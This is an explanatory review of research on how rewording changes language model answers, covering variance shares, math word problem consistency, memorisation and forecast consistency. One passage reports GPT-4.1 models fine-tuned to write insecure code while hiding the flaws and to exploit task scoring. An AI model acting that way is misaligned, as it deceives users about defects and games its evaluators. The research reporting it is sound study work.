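A request, in this framework, is what the user wants to know. The vitamin C in an orange is one request and the vitamin C in a kiwi is another, and each can take many wordings. Let v be the number in one answer, I the request and p the exact prompt. The variance of v then splits into three parts:

Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)].

E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "given". The first part is the variance among the average answers to different requests. The second part is the variance among the average answers to different wordings of the same request, averaged over all requests. The third part is the variance among answers to an identical prompt, averaged over all prompts. Dividing each part by Var(v) gives intent sensitivity (IS), articulation sensitivity (AS) and model uncertainty (MU), which add up to one.

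MU includes sampling variability, but Kunievsky and Evans point out that it also reflects gaps in the model's knowledge and how open-ended the question is. A high MU is a defect when the question is 1 + 1 but natural when it is about delivery times. Studies of ratings similarly separate variation due to the random seed from variation due to the prompt.

Two further scores combine the shares:

MVS = IS / (IS + AS)

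ICI = 2 × IS × MVS / (IS + MVS).

The meaningful variability share (MVS) is the fraction of the variation, excluding the remainder, that comes from the request. The intent comprehension index (ICI) is the harmonic mean of IS and MVS, so it is high only when both are high. Substituting the formula for MVS gives ICI = 2 × IS / (1 + IS + AS), so the index penalizes variation from wording only lightly. With an IS of 0.5, the ICI is 0.67 if the other half of the variance is random and 0.50 if all of it comes from wording.

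Suppose two requests are each worded two ways. The mean answers are 40 and 60 for the first request's wordings and 90 and 110 for the second's, and answers to any one prompt have a variance of 100. The request means are 50 and 100, each 25 from the overall mean, so the variance between requests is 25² = 625. Each wording's mean is 10 from its request's mean, so the variance from wording is 10² = 100. Adding the variance of 100 within each prompt gives a total of 825, and the shares are 0.76 for IS, 0.12 for AS and 0.12 for MU.

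If the wording shift stays at plus or minus 10, but the request means change to 50 and 70 and the variance within each prompt changes to 1,800, the total variance becomes 100 + 100 + 1,800 = 2,000. AS then falls to 0.05, even though rewording moves the answer as much as before. The two middle rows of the table each show the result of only one of these two changes.

| Case | Variance from request | From wording | Within a prompt | IS | AS | MU | MVS | ICI |
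|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 625 | 100 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| More random variation | 625 | 100 | 1,800 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Requests closer together | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Both changes | 100 | 100 | 1,800 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The effect of wording is the same in every row, yet AS ranges from 0.04 to 0.33. Giving all models the same requests doesn't solve this, because models differ in how random their answers are and in how far apart they place the requests. The MVS is unaffected by differences in randomness, but it still depends on how far apart a model places the requests.

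### Translation chains

The questions in the revised version ask for guesstimates in five domains: transportation, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. A language model generated them automatically, leaving one gap in each for the researchers to fill in 12 ways. One question asks for the average shelf life of a product in an American grocery store, such as milk, eggs or spinach. Another asks how much energy an adult uses in an hour of an activity such as walking, typing or gardening.

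Kunievsky and Evans reworded each question by having GPT-4.1 translate it into one language, then into a second, and then back into English. At least one of the two languages was Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, which differ greatly from English in structure. GPT-4.1 then checked that the result kept the original meaning and speaker. From 500 candidates per question, the researchers kept the 10 that were furthest apart according to sentence embeddings, which represent a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. This avoids near-duplicates, but it probably also favours candidates whose meaning has drifted.

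Three Llama models (3B, 8B and 70B parameters) and two Gemma 3 models (12B and 27B) each answered every prompt 25 times at temperature 1. The models had a standing instruction to give a best guess as a single number with a unit. GPT-4.1-mini extracted the numbers and averaged the two ends of any range. If an answer contained no number, the researchers ran the prompt again, so missing answers do not count as zeros here. The researchers also removed answers more than three standard deviations from the mean for the request.

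The paper reports a total of about 1.77 million answers. Its appendix on the experiment lists 24 questions per domain, or 120 in all, so the full grid is 120 × 12 × 10 × 25 answers for each of five models, or 1.8 million. The removal of outliers may account for the difference. One chart caption gives only 100 questions, which would cap the total at 1.5 million, so the caption is probably wrong or covers a subset.

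Two people checked 200 pairs of original and reworded questions. One judged that 95% of the rewordings kept the request, the other 91%, and both judged it kept in 175 pairs. Some of the printed examples change the meaning slightly, such as replacing crates of apples with boxes of apples, or warehouse workers with warehouse operators. A crate may hold more than a box, so a different answer could be correct. If larger models detect such differences more often, part of their AS is correct behaviour.

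In the 2025 version, the researchers also tried rewordings that didn't come from translation. They had GPT-4o-mini read a scenario and write a question about it as a survey participant would. The results for Llama 8B and 70B were similar to those from translated questions.

### Keeping chance out of the wording share

The average of 25 answers to a prompt is only an estimate of that prompt's true mean. Two wordings with the same true mean will therefore have somewhat different sample means, and this difference would be counted as an effect of wording in a simple calculation. In the example with a within-prompt variance of 1,800, the mean of 25 answers has a sampling variance of 1,800 / 25 = 72. With many wordings, this would inflate the estimated wording variance from 100 to about 172.

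Kunievsky and Evans correct for this with a mixed-effects model,

y = μ + u + v + ε,

where μ is the overall mean, u the shift for the request, v the further shift for the wording and ε the random remainder. The model treats u, v and ε as draws from three normal distributions and estimates their variances together. Because it knows how noisy each average is, it pulls the noisiest ones towards the overall mean and does not treat all the differences between them as real.

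The correction seems to work. The average AS was 0.158 with 5 of the 25 answers per prompt and 0.157 with all 25. Given the random variation in the data, the simple calculation would have put AS about 0.07 higher with 5 answers than with 25.

In a second check, the average AS was between 0.262 and 0.268 under three different assumptions about the distribution of the noise. One of these, the normal distribution, should match the main analysis, but it gives 0.266 instead of 0.157. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which may come from using a different set of questions. Either way, the average share due to wording is uncertain, since the higher estimate is more than 50% above the lower one.

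### Larger models have higher wording shares

IS averages about 20% for Llama 3B and 8B and about 50% for the three larger models. In the small models, most of the variation is random and would remain even if the user repeated the same request in the same words. The larger models distinguish between requests much better, but their AS is also higher. Across all five models, IS averages 38.5%, AS 15.7% and MU 45.8%.

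Kunievsky and Evans see this as a mixed result because they think larger models respond more to what the user wants and, to a lesser extent, more to how the user words it. In the 2025 version, they call this a trade-off between generalizing over meaning and reacting to surface cues, and they describe the advantage of size as uneven. Llama 70B had the highest MVS in four of the five domains, all but personal finance, but its lead was often small.

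The revised version illustrates the range with individual questions. When asked how many bicycles cross a city's main bridge per hour at different times, Llama 3B had an IS of 0.03, an AS of 0.04 and an MU of 0.93. Its answers for mornings, evenings and weekends overlapped almost completely. When asked about average daily waiting times for buses, parcels, medical appointments and other things, Llama 70B had an IS of 0.76, an AS of 0.14 and an MU of 0.09. Llama 3B's lower AS is weak evidence that it is steadier, because over nine-tenths of the variance in its answers was random.

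On one question, wording clearly had more effect than random variation. When Gemma 27B estimated how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends on event coordination, AS was 0.69. Some rewordings produced answers around 40 hours, others 60 to 80, and others mostly above 100. The question doesn't give the department's size, so a small change in wording may have changed the model's assumption about it.

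A smaller experiment asked the same five models for bank decisions instead of estimates. They approved or rejected loans and rated credit risk from 1 to 5, with 12 invented applicants per task and 10 rewordings of the instructions. The decisions are categories, so the shares of variation come from entropy instead of variance. The small Llama models' answers again varied mostly at random, the Gemma models' answers depended mostly on the applicant's profile, and Llama 70B's answers depended on the profile but also noticeably on the wording. The shares are based on observed frequencies without a correction for chance, so they somewhat overstate the effect of wording, particularly for the most random models.

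### Shares and absolute effects

The three shares add up to one, so less random variation in larger models would raise their combined IS and AS even if wording had no more effect than before. Multiplying AS by the total variance removes this problem. The product is the absolute variance due to wording, and its square root is roughly how far a rewording typically moves the mean answer, in dollars or minutes.

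The 2025 version of Kunievsky and Evans reports both numbers for each of its 15 questions, with 3 requests per question, 50 rewordings and 50 answers to each prompt. The table shows this calculation for seven of the questions and the three Llama models.

| Question | AS, 3B | AS, 8B | AS, 70B | Wording SD, 3B | Wording SD, 8B | Wording SD, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent equivalent to buying a house ($ per month) | 0.059 | 0.050 | 0.167 | 4,080 | 1,650 | 600 |
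| Annual car expenses ($) | 0.052 | 0.055 | 0.074 | 1,770 | 950 | 700 |
| Shipping boxes to Chicago ($) | 0.069 | 0.077 | 0.092 | 10,310 | 8,710 | 3,500 |
| Delivery route (minutes) | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.077 | 120 | 86 | 55 |
| Federal tax ($) | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 2,330 | 1,340 | 350 |
| Calories burned on a hike | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.029 | 880 | 980 | 370 |
| Days a supply of prednisone lasts | 0.138 | 0.093 | 0.006 | 67 | 64 | 12 |

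For the rent question, the share due to wording nearly tripled from Llama 3B to Llama 70B, while the effect in dollars fell by 85%. Wording moved the 70B model's answers less than the 3B model's on 13 of the 15 questions, although AS was higher for the 70B model on nine of those 13. On the other two questions, both about travel, wording moved the 70B model's answers more than twice as much for the trip to Miami and about 14% more for the commute to Boston. Wording also moved the 70B model's answers less than Llama 8B's on 12 of the 15 questions.

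The two Gemma models show no such trend. Rewording changed the 27B model's answers more than the 12B model's on eight questions and less on seven. A modest effect of size would be hard to detect here, because the larger Gemma model is only a little more than twice the size of the smaller one, while the largest Llama model is 23 times the size of the smallest.

The Llama result needs some caution because a few extreme answers can dominate a variance. On a question about how many trucks to rent for 150 to 1,000 moving boxes, Llama 3B's answers had a standard deviation of 226 trucks, compared with 1.6 for Llama 70B's. With 50 answers per prompt, chance could raise AS by as much as about 0.02 if the researchers used simple averages in this version. Subtracting that chance component from every share still leaves Llama 70B with the smaller wording effect on 13 of the 15 questions.

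Some of the extreme answers must be errors in extracting the numbers from the models' replies. One question asks how many kilos a person who weighs 80 kg would gain or lose in a month on a given diet, and the answers recorded for Gemma 12B have a standard deviation of about 5,500 kg. The extraction program may have picked up calories instead of kilos. Models can also confuse units. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and Andreas) excluded Llama 3.1 8B from its own test of open estimates because the model failed to interpret units correctly.

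The tables also omit the mean answers, so readers can't calculate a CV. If Llama 3B's estimates were several times larger than Llama 70B's, the relative effect of wording may have fallen less than the absolute effect. But all models received the same requests, and a user who wants a rent estimate cares about the error in dollars. On these 15 questions, Llama 70B's higher AS is therefore poor evidence that wording changes its answers more.

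Runs at lower temperatures complicate this account. Kunievsky and Evans repeated 25 of the later questions at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.5. At 0.2, MU fell for every model, and fell most for the small ones. They report that the larger Llama and Gemma models still seemed more sensitive to wording, while the small Llama models were relatively more responsive to the request. The results at 0.5 were in between.

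If less random variation were the only reason for the larger models' higher AS, the difference should have shrunk at 0.2. The paper presents these results only as charts, without numbers or total variances, so the absolute effects at 0.2 are unknown. The comparison is also still between shares of variance, and a small model can get a low AS by giving very different answers to different requests, even if those answers are wrong. For example, if a model puts the shelf life of milk at 2 days and of eggs at 900, its variance between requests is so large that a wording shift of 20 days is small by comparison.

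### Random variation under greedy decoding

Lehmann and colleagues used greedy decoding for looked-up facts, and the CV generally fell as models grew. The AS, however, was higher in larger models. One possible explanation is that greedy decoding makes a small model's random variation look like sensitivity to wording. This is an inference from how decoding works, and neither experiment tested it.

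Suppose a small model gives two answers to a question almost equal probability, while a larger model gives one of them a clearly higher probability. Rewording the question changes the probabilities slightly in the small model and rather more in the large one.

| Model | First wording | Second wording | Wording SD at temperature 1 | Wording SD under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 (51%) or 90 (49%) | 30 (49%) or 90 (51%) | 0.6 | 30 |
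| Large | 50 (90%) or 90 (10%) | 50 (80%) or 90 (20%) | 2 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the small model's mean answer changes only from 59.4 to 60.6 between the two wordings, and almost all of its variation is random. The large model's mean changes more than three times as much, from 54 to 58. Under greedy decoding, the small model changes more, answering 30 to one wording and 90 to the other, while the large model answers 50 to both.

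If small models more often give their top answers nearly equal probabilities, both published results could be correct. In small models, sampling at temperature 1 would show mostly random variation, while greedy decoding would show large jumps between wordings. Those jumps would affect anyone who uses greedy decoding, but they wouldn't mean that wording strongly influences the model's probabilities.

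The same example contradicts the suggestion in the 2025 version of Kunievsky and Evans that the MVS approximates the split at temperature zero. The MVS uses mean answers at temperature 1, which barely change near a tie even when the greedy answer jumps.

The runs at temperature 0.2 neither support this explanation nor rule it out. Wording didn't come to account for a larger share of the variation in small models than in large ones. But at 0.2, the small model in the example would choose between its two answers about 55 to 45, so its answers would still look mostly random, and its mean would move by only 3 in either direction. A direct test would run the same rewordings at temperatures zero and one and report the effect of wording in the original units.

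### Framings that add a cue

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, made a similar split with newer models. They asked 20 short questions, such as whether goldfish have three-second memories or whether shaving makes hair grow back thicker. Each question had a neutral version and two versions with a cue that should not affect the answer. In the cued versions, the user offered a tip or made a threat, wanted an explanation for a child or for an expert, or hoped for a yes or for a no. Each cue adds information or pressure, so these versions are not pure rewordings.

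The researchers ran each version 20 times and gave all 60 answers to another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which sorted them into incompatible positions. Two answers that say yes in different words share a position. The measure of spread is the entropy H of the positions, and it splits in two:

H(G) = I(G; V) + H(G | V),

where G is the position and V the version of the question. H(G | V) is the spread among answers to one version, averaged over the three versions. I(G; V) is the extra spread that appears when the answers to all three are pooled, and it corresponds to the effect of framing. Both parts are in nats, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms, so they are absolute amounts and not shares of a total.

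The 16 commercial models hardly varied. Each took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half did so on all 20. Their mean spread was below 0.08 nats. The group includes GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest versions in their series, so any effect of size on these questions must be small.

The models whose answers varied most were GPT-4.1 models with extra training on a narrow set of bad examples. One had learned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, and another to exploit the way a task is scored. Both took more than one position on every question, and their mean spreads were 0.54 and 0.64 nats, equivalent to 1.7 and 1.9 equally common positions. Wherever a model's answers varied appreciably, the spread within one version of a question was several times the spread due to framing. The true ratio is probably higher, because even a model that ignored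 the cues would show a little framing effect by chance in samples of 20.

This matches the result for the small Llama models, whose answers also varied more at random than with wording. But the commercial models were asked questions with clear answers, and the scoring ignores quantities, so the experiment can't show whether they would be equally steady when estimating delivery times or shipping costs.

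The same paper contains a clearer case of a share that rises with model size while the underlying variation falls. Hägele and colleagues had reported in 2026 that the share of a model's error due to inconsistency, as opposed to a consistent tendency to be wrong, grows with size. Graham and colleagues show that on a multiple-choice question this share is roughly

(1 − pₘ) / (1 − p_c),

where pₘ is the frequency of the model's most common answer and p_c that of the correct answer. A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1, the maximum, because its most common answer is the correct one. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the correct one once scores 0.125. Both depart from their usual answer equally often.

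Graham and colleagues then recalculated the results for three model families on the hardest fifth of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. In Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the share was higher for the largest model than for the smallest. Four other measures of the same answers, including entropy and how often two runs disagree, fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families.

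## Calculated answers: word problems and mathematics

Unlike a question that calls for an open estimate, a math word problem normally includes every number needed and has one correct answer. If two wordings of a problem have the same meaning and a model answers them differently, at least one answer is wrong.

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two public sets of such problems. They drew 989 problems at random from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, but only 152 from MATH-500, which contains harder problems, many of them from competitions. Six of the models are Qwen3 models with 0.6B to 32B parameters. The others are three open models with 7B or 8B parameters and four GPT models, the newest of which is GPT-4.1.

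### Making and scoring the rewordings

GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the rewordings. For each one, the researchers gave it either a structural hint, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as casual or polite. They kept only rewordings that shared less than 80% of their words with the original and had the same meaning. GPT-4.1 Mini had to judge that both versions asked for exactly the same information, and a much smaller model, built to recognise when one text implies another, had to find that each version implied the other. An average of 8.4 rewordings per GSM8K problem passed.

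The researchers label each answer right or wrong. The mismatch rate is the share of problems on which the label for the original wording differs from the majority label among the rewordings. The disagreement rate is the share on which the labels are not all the same. The researchers also report how many problems a model solves in every wording and how many in at least one. If a model solves the original and six of eight rewordings, the problem counts toward the disagreement rate and the number solved at least once, but not toward the mismatch rate or the number solved every time.

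### Disagreement falls with size in the Qwen3 family

The table shows the results without long written reasoning, all in per cent.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy, original | GSM8K accuracy, average over wordings | GSM8K mismatch | GSM8K disagreement | MATH-500 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.7 | 58.3 | 17.7 | 47.6 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.1 | 77.4 | 11.4 | 31.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 85.6 | 5.7 | 23.1 | 14.6 |
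| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 87.0 | 4.8 | 20.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6 | 89.0 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.2 | 88.9 | 4.1 | 16.5 | 12.3 |

On GSM8K, disagreement falls with each increase in model size, but most of the fall comes before 4B. On MATH-500, it nearly doubles from the 14B model (9 of 143 problems) to the 32B model (18 of 146). These counts are very small and the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 3 to 12% and 8 to 19%, overlap, so the rise may well be due to chance. The totals differ because each model's results leave out some problems. Qwen3-0.6B's results include the fewest problems, 129, and if it gave no readable answer to the missing ones, it looks a little better here than it is.

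Disagreement rates are closely tied to accuracy, with more accurate models disagreeing less. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B both solve about 91% of the original GSM8K problems, and their disagreement rates are 22.1% and 23.1%. Llama 3.1 8B is nearly five times the size of Qwen3-1.7B but only slightly more accurate, and its disagreement rate is only slightly lower, at 28.5%. Some link is inevitable when answers are labelled right or wrong, since a model that solved every wording of every problem would have a disagreement rate of zero.

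The exact rates are uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The share of GSM8K problems that GPT-4.1 solves in every wording is listed as 70.0% in one place and 87.2% in another. GPT-4.1 solves 96.5% in at least one wording, so the share it solves in some wordings but not others must be either 26.5% or 9.3%. The published disagreement rate is 15.1%, which matches neither. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding shares are 28.8% or 10.7%, and the published rate is 16.5%. Whichever version is correct, disagreement falls by more than half from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest.

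### Different numbers, with and without reasoning

Faghih and colleagues also compared the models' numerical answers, because right-or-wrong labels miss a change from one wrong number to another. The next table gives the chance that two randomly drawn wordings of the same problem receive different labels or different numbers. It includes runs in which the models wrote a long chain of reasoning before answering.

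| Model | GSM8K, labels | GSM8K, numbers | GSM8K, numbers, with reasoning | MATH-500, numbers | MATH-500, numbers, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
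| Qwen3-32B | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The smallest model gives different numbers for two wordings of a GSM8K problem 42% of the time, but only 23% of the time is one answer right and the other wrong. These two measures nearly coincide for the largest model because it is seldom wrong, and so rarely gives two different wrong numbers. Steadiness therefore improves more with model size when measured by whether the number changes than by whether its correctness changes.

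Reasoning made all six models steadier on both sets. Qwen3-4B with reasoning was slightly steadier on GSM8K than Qwen3-32B without it, and on MATH-500 even Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning was steadier than Qwen3-32B without it. From 4B upwards, larger models were hardly any steadier when they reasoned. The smallest model's improvement may be smaller than it appears, because its reasoning runs left out more problems than the other models' did and have results for only 113 of the 152 MATH-500 problems.

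### Why the strongest models stop near 16%

Without long reasoning, the five strongest models on GSM8K (Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini) all have disagreement rates between 15 and 17%. Average accuracy over the wordings is also 3.3 to 6.4 points below accuracy on the original for all 13 models, with no clear relation to size. It would be odd for a real weakness with language to lower the accuracy of a 0.6B model and GPT-4.1 by about the same amount, whereas a defect in the rewordings would affect all the models.

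In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reworded a GSM8K problem in which Jenna has four roommates and they divide a monthly electricity bill of $100 equally. The problem asks how much each roommate pays per year. The official answer is $240, which assumes that Jenna pays a fifth. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered $300 in 80% of runs, apparently dividing the bill by four. In the reworded version, Jenna shares an apartment with four other people, which makes it clearer that five people pay. The model gave the official answer to this version in 95% of runs. Its change of answer was reasonable because the rewording had settled an ambiguity.

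Some checks would miss this. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, a 2026 paper on reasoning in different languages, accepts a reworded problem only if it contains exactly the same numbers as the original. Both versions of Jenna's problem contain a 4 and a 100, so the rewording would pass.

Faghih and colleagues had five people judge about 1,250 pairs of questions from all their test sets. The judges agreed with the automatic checks in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the set, and least often on GSM8K, at 92.4%. Even a small error rate could affect many problems, because each has more than eight rewordings. If 7.6% of rewordings changed the meaning and these were scattered at random, 49% of problems would have at least one. Many of these changes would leave the correct answer intact, but if only 2% of rewordings changed it, about 16% of problems would be affected,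 enough to account for the whole published floor.

The pattern of errors also fits faulty rewordings. One bad rewording in eight lowers a model's average accuracy but rarely changes its majority answer. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, average accuracy falls by 4.3 points and the accuracy of the majority answer by 0.4. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B solved every original MATH-500 problem in their results and averaged about 97% over all wordings. Qwen3-1.7B fell by a similar amount, from 98.4% to 95.9%. If these models failed on the same few rewordings, the rewordings would be the likely cause, but the paper doesn't report whether they did.

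To address this doubt, the researchers repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter check, keeping a rewording only if both GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 judged its meaning unchanged. This raised human agreement to about 97.7% and left an average of 7.3 rewordings per problem. They conclude that the instability remains. However, their table for this check covers only the mismatch rate and the accuracy of the majority answer, and a single bad rewording seldom affects either. A chart shows that a substantial gap remains between the problems solved at least once and those solved every time, but the paper gives no numbers for it. Even at 97.7% agreement, about 16% of problems could contain a rewording with a changed meaning.

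The mismatch rates in that table strengthen the doubt. The stricter check cut the rate from 3.1 to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, from 2.7 to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 4.1 to 2.9% for Qwen3-32B, but the rate for Qwen3-0.6B rose slightly, from 17.7 to 18.8%. A sizeable part of the strong models' mismatches therefore seems to have come from rewordings that GPT-5 rejected, while the weakest model's mismatches had other causes.

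Defects in the original problems contribute less. *KisMATH* (2025) examined 1,000 GSM8K problems on which a strong model's answers could reveal errors in the answer key, and found 9 ambiguous questions and 11 wrong official answers. A wrong official answer doesn't create disagreement if the model always gives the same result. Such defects also don't explain all the failures of strong models. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up 15 popular tests and found that leading models still failed some elementary word problems.

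A solver can check more directly whether a reworded problem still has the same answer. *Magenta* (2026) reworded the problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, and tested two models alone and with a system that uses formal proof checking. With that system, both models solved every problem in both versions, so the official answers could still be reached after rewording. Alone, the 375B model fell from 27 to 26 of the 30 problems (90.0 to 86.7%), and the 7B model from 24 to 21 (80.0 to 70.0%).

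Faulty rewordings probably explain much of the floor in disagreement on GSM8K, so the strongest models' true sensitivity is unknown. But faulty rewordings cannot explain why disagreement falls as models get larger. A rewording that changes the correct answer hurts a model only on problems it would otherwise have solved, so it hurts accurate models most. Without such rewordings, disagreement would probably fall more steeply with size.

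### Memorised problems

Models may also have seen the test problems and their answers during training, so a model could solve the published wording from memory and fail on an unfamiliar one. Good evidence shows that such leaks occur. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) cut off MATH-500 questions partway through, and Qwen2.5 models could often supply the missing text and still reach the correct answer. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) computed a contamination score for MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500. Qwen3-4B scored 45.9%, compared with 14.8% for Pythia-1.4B, an older model. The same paper found signs that GSM8K had also partly leaked, which disappeared when the researchers redefined the arithmetic operators in the problems.

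Faghih and colleagues reply that answers change in both directions. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B solved 29 problems in the original wording that it got wrong in most rewordings, and it got 11 wrong in the original wording that it solved in most rewordings. For Qwen3-0.6B, the numbers were about 94 and 72. Memory of the original text cannot explain why a model solves some problems only when they are reworded. It could still explain some of the gap between the two counts, because other causes can change answers in both directions at the same time.

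Memorisation of the exact original wording can explain at most a quarter of the disagreement in the five strongest models. Such memorisation adds a disagreement only when a model gives the same answer to every rewording and a different answer to the original. Every such problem counts as a mismatch, and these models have mismatch rates of only 2.7 to 4.1%. Memorisation could explain more of the disagreement if rewordings close to the original also trigger the memorised answer and others do not.

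Memory can also make a model look steadier. A model that recognises Jenna's electricity bill in any wording can repeat the answer it has learned without calculating. If larger models remember more of GSM8K, part of their advantage comes from memory. New problems help to separate memory from calculation. On AIME 2026, rewording again lowered the smaller model's score more than the larger model's, but the difference was only two problems, which is weak evidence.

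### Models that look steady because they always fail

Faghih and colleagues also used SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where "not attempted" is a third possible label. By disagreement rate alone, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, was by far the steadiest of its family at 8.2%, but it got none of the original questions right. Qwen3-1.7B answered 1.1% correctly and had a disagreement rate of 47.2%, and Qwen3-32B answered 4.2% correctly and had a rate of 35.5%.

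Qwen3-0.6B had a mismatch rate of 9.1% because it made no attempt at 90% of the original questions and 96% of the rewordings, so most of its responses had the same label. With reasoning switched on, it attempted 62% of the original questions and its mismatch rate rose to 28.4%, though it still got only 0.7% right. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B also left more than 95% of the questions unattempted, and had disagreement rates of 5% or less.

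The same thing happens in mathematics when a model is usually wrong. Llama 3 8B solved 30% of the original MATH-500 problems and Qwen3-1.7B solved 81%. Between two wordings of a problem, each model's label (correct or incorrect) changed 11% of the time, but Llama's number changed 45% of the time and Qwen's 19%. Llama's label changed less often than its number because the model usually replaced one wrong number with another.

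Zhou and colleagues found a similar reversal when they measured how much a model's success rate varies between wordings. On GSM8K, the standard deviation was 9.7 points for GPT-4 and 18.9 for Llama 2 70B, using rewordings that each model wrote for itself with the help of examples. On MATH, it was 17.0 for GPT-4 and 12.2 for Llama 2, which solved only about a tenth of the problems. *Assessing Reliability of BERT-Based Models on Question Answering Tasks* (2026) concludes that consistency scores are of little use for a model with very low accuracy.

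### Other tests with altered problems

Early studies found larger changes than recent ones. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer GSM8K problems 40 times each in the original wording and in a new one. Rewording one problem raised the model's success rate from 5% to 100%. About 12% of rewordings raised the rate by more than 25 points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25 points.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) went beyond rewording by changing the names and numbers in GSM8K problems and adding steps to some. New numbers change the correct answer, so a lower score can reflect harder arithmetic as well as unfamiliar text. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, a 2026 study of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 1.3 points when it reasoned step by step, and only 1.8% of problems went from right to wrong. Having the model write and run code instead did not make it more robust.

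In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) changed each problem's story, names and letters for unknowns but kept the numbers and the answer. A problem about dog walkers, for example, became one about book collectors. They made four variants of each of 130 problems, checked them by hand and tested 34 models. In two families, the larger models were clearly steadier. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models lost 9.6 points at 1.5B, 6.0 at 7B and 1.1 at 32B, and OpenMath-Nemotron lost 11.5 at 1.5B and 0.9 at 7B.

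Qwen3 showed no such trend. From 0.6B to 32B, the accuracy of its six main models changed by +3.2, −2.2, −5.2, +1.8, −1.7 and −4.4 points. The 0.6B model solved only about 35% of the originals, so its gain is not a sign of robustness, and Kirtane and colleagues warn against reading such gains that way. With only 130 originals, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 3 points, so much of the variation between models could be chance. Switches from right to wrong and from wrong to right also cancel out in the net change, which is why the family's disagreement rates can fall smoothly while these figures do not.

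More unusual changes to a problem usually cause larger losses in accuracy. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), two kinds of surface change to 159 MATH problems lowered the accuracy of all six models tested, by as much as 21.4 points for GPT-4.1 Nano. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) attribute some errors to unfamiliar sentence structure, which leads models to apply a familiar method to the wrong problem. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) searched for changes that make models fail, and reached failure rates above 60% on GSM8K and MATH-500 for all but one model. Users are unlikely to type the worst-case wordings that such a search finds.

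Rewording can also raise accuracy. Han, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Problem Paraphrasing*, combined each MATH-500 problem with its five best rewordings and improved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 8.4%. Faghih and colleagues asked models to reword each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, but mostly because they attempted more questions. Qwen3-8B's share of correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its share of incorrect answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%.

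## Probabilities and ratings

The coefficient of variation is poorly suited to numbers with a fixed range, such as probabilities or marks out of ten, so researchers who study forecasts and ratings use other measures of spread. But these measures can make a model that uses only a few different values look steady when it isn't.

### The profit from two inconsistent forecasts

Two wordings of the same forecasting question should get the same probability. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure departures from this rule by treating each forecast as the price in a small betting market and calculating the profit a trader could guarantee. A trader who moves the price from p to r earns ln r − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Any such trade on a single forecast loses money in one of the two cases. But if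 a model gives different probabilities to two wordings, the trader can raise the lower price and reduce the higher one to make a profit whether or not the event happens.

For a question with probability p and its negation with probability n, the largest guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n) ).

A probability of n that something will not happen is a probability of q = 1 − n that it will. Substituting q gives the formula for two rewordings:

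V = −2 ln( √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ).

Working through the trade leads to the same result. The trader does best by moving both prices to a common value r, which earns 2 ln r − ln(pq) if the event happens and 2 ln(1 − r) − ln((1 − p)(1 − q)) if it doesn't. Raising r increases one of these amounts and reduces the other, so the guaranteed profit is largest when they are equal. That happens at

r = √(pq) / ( √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ),

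and putting this r into either amount gives V.

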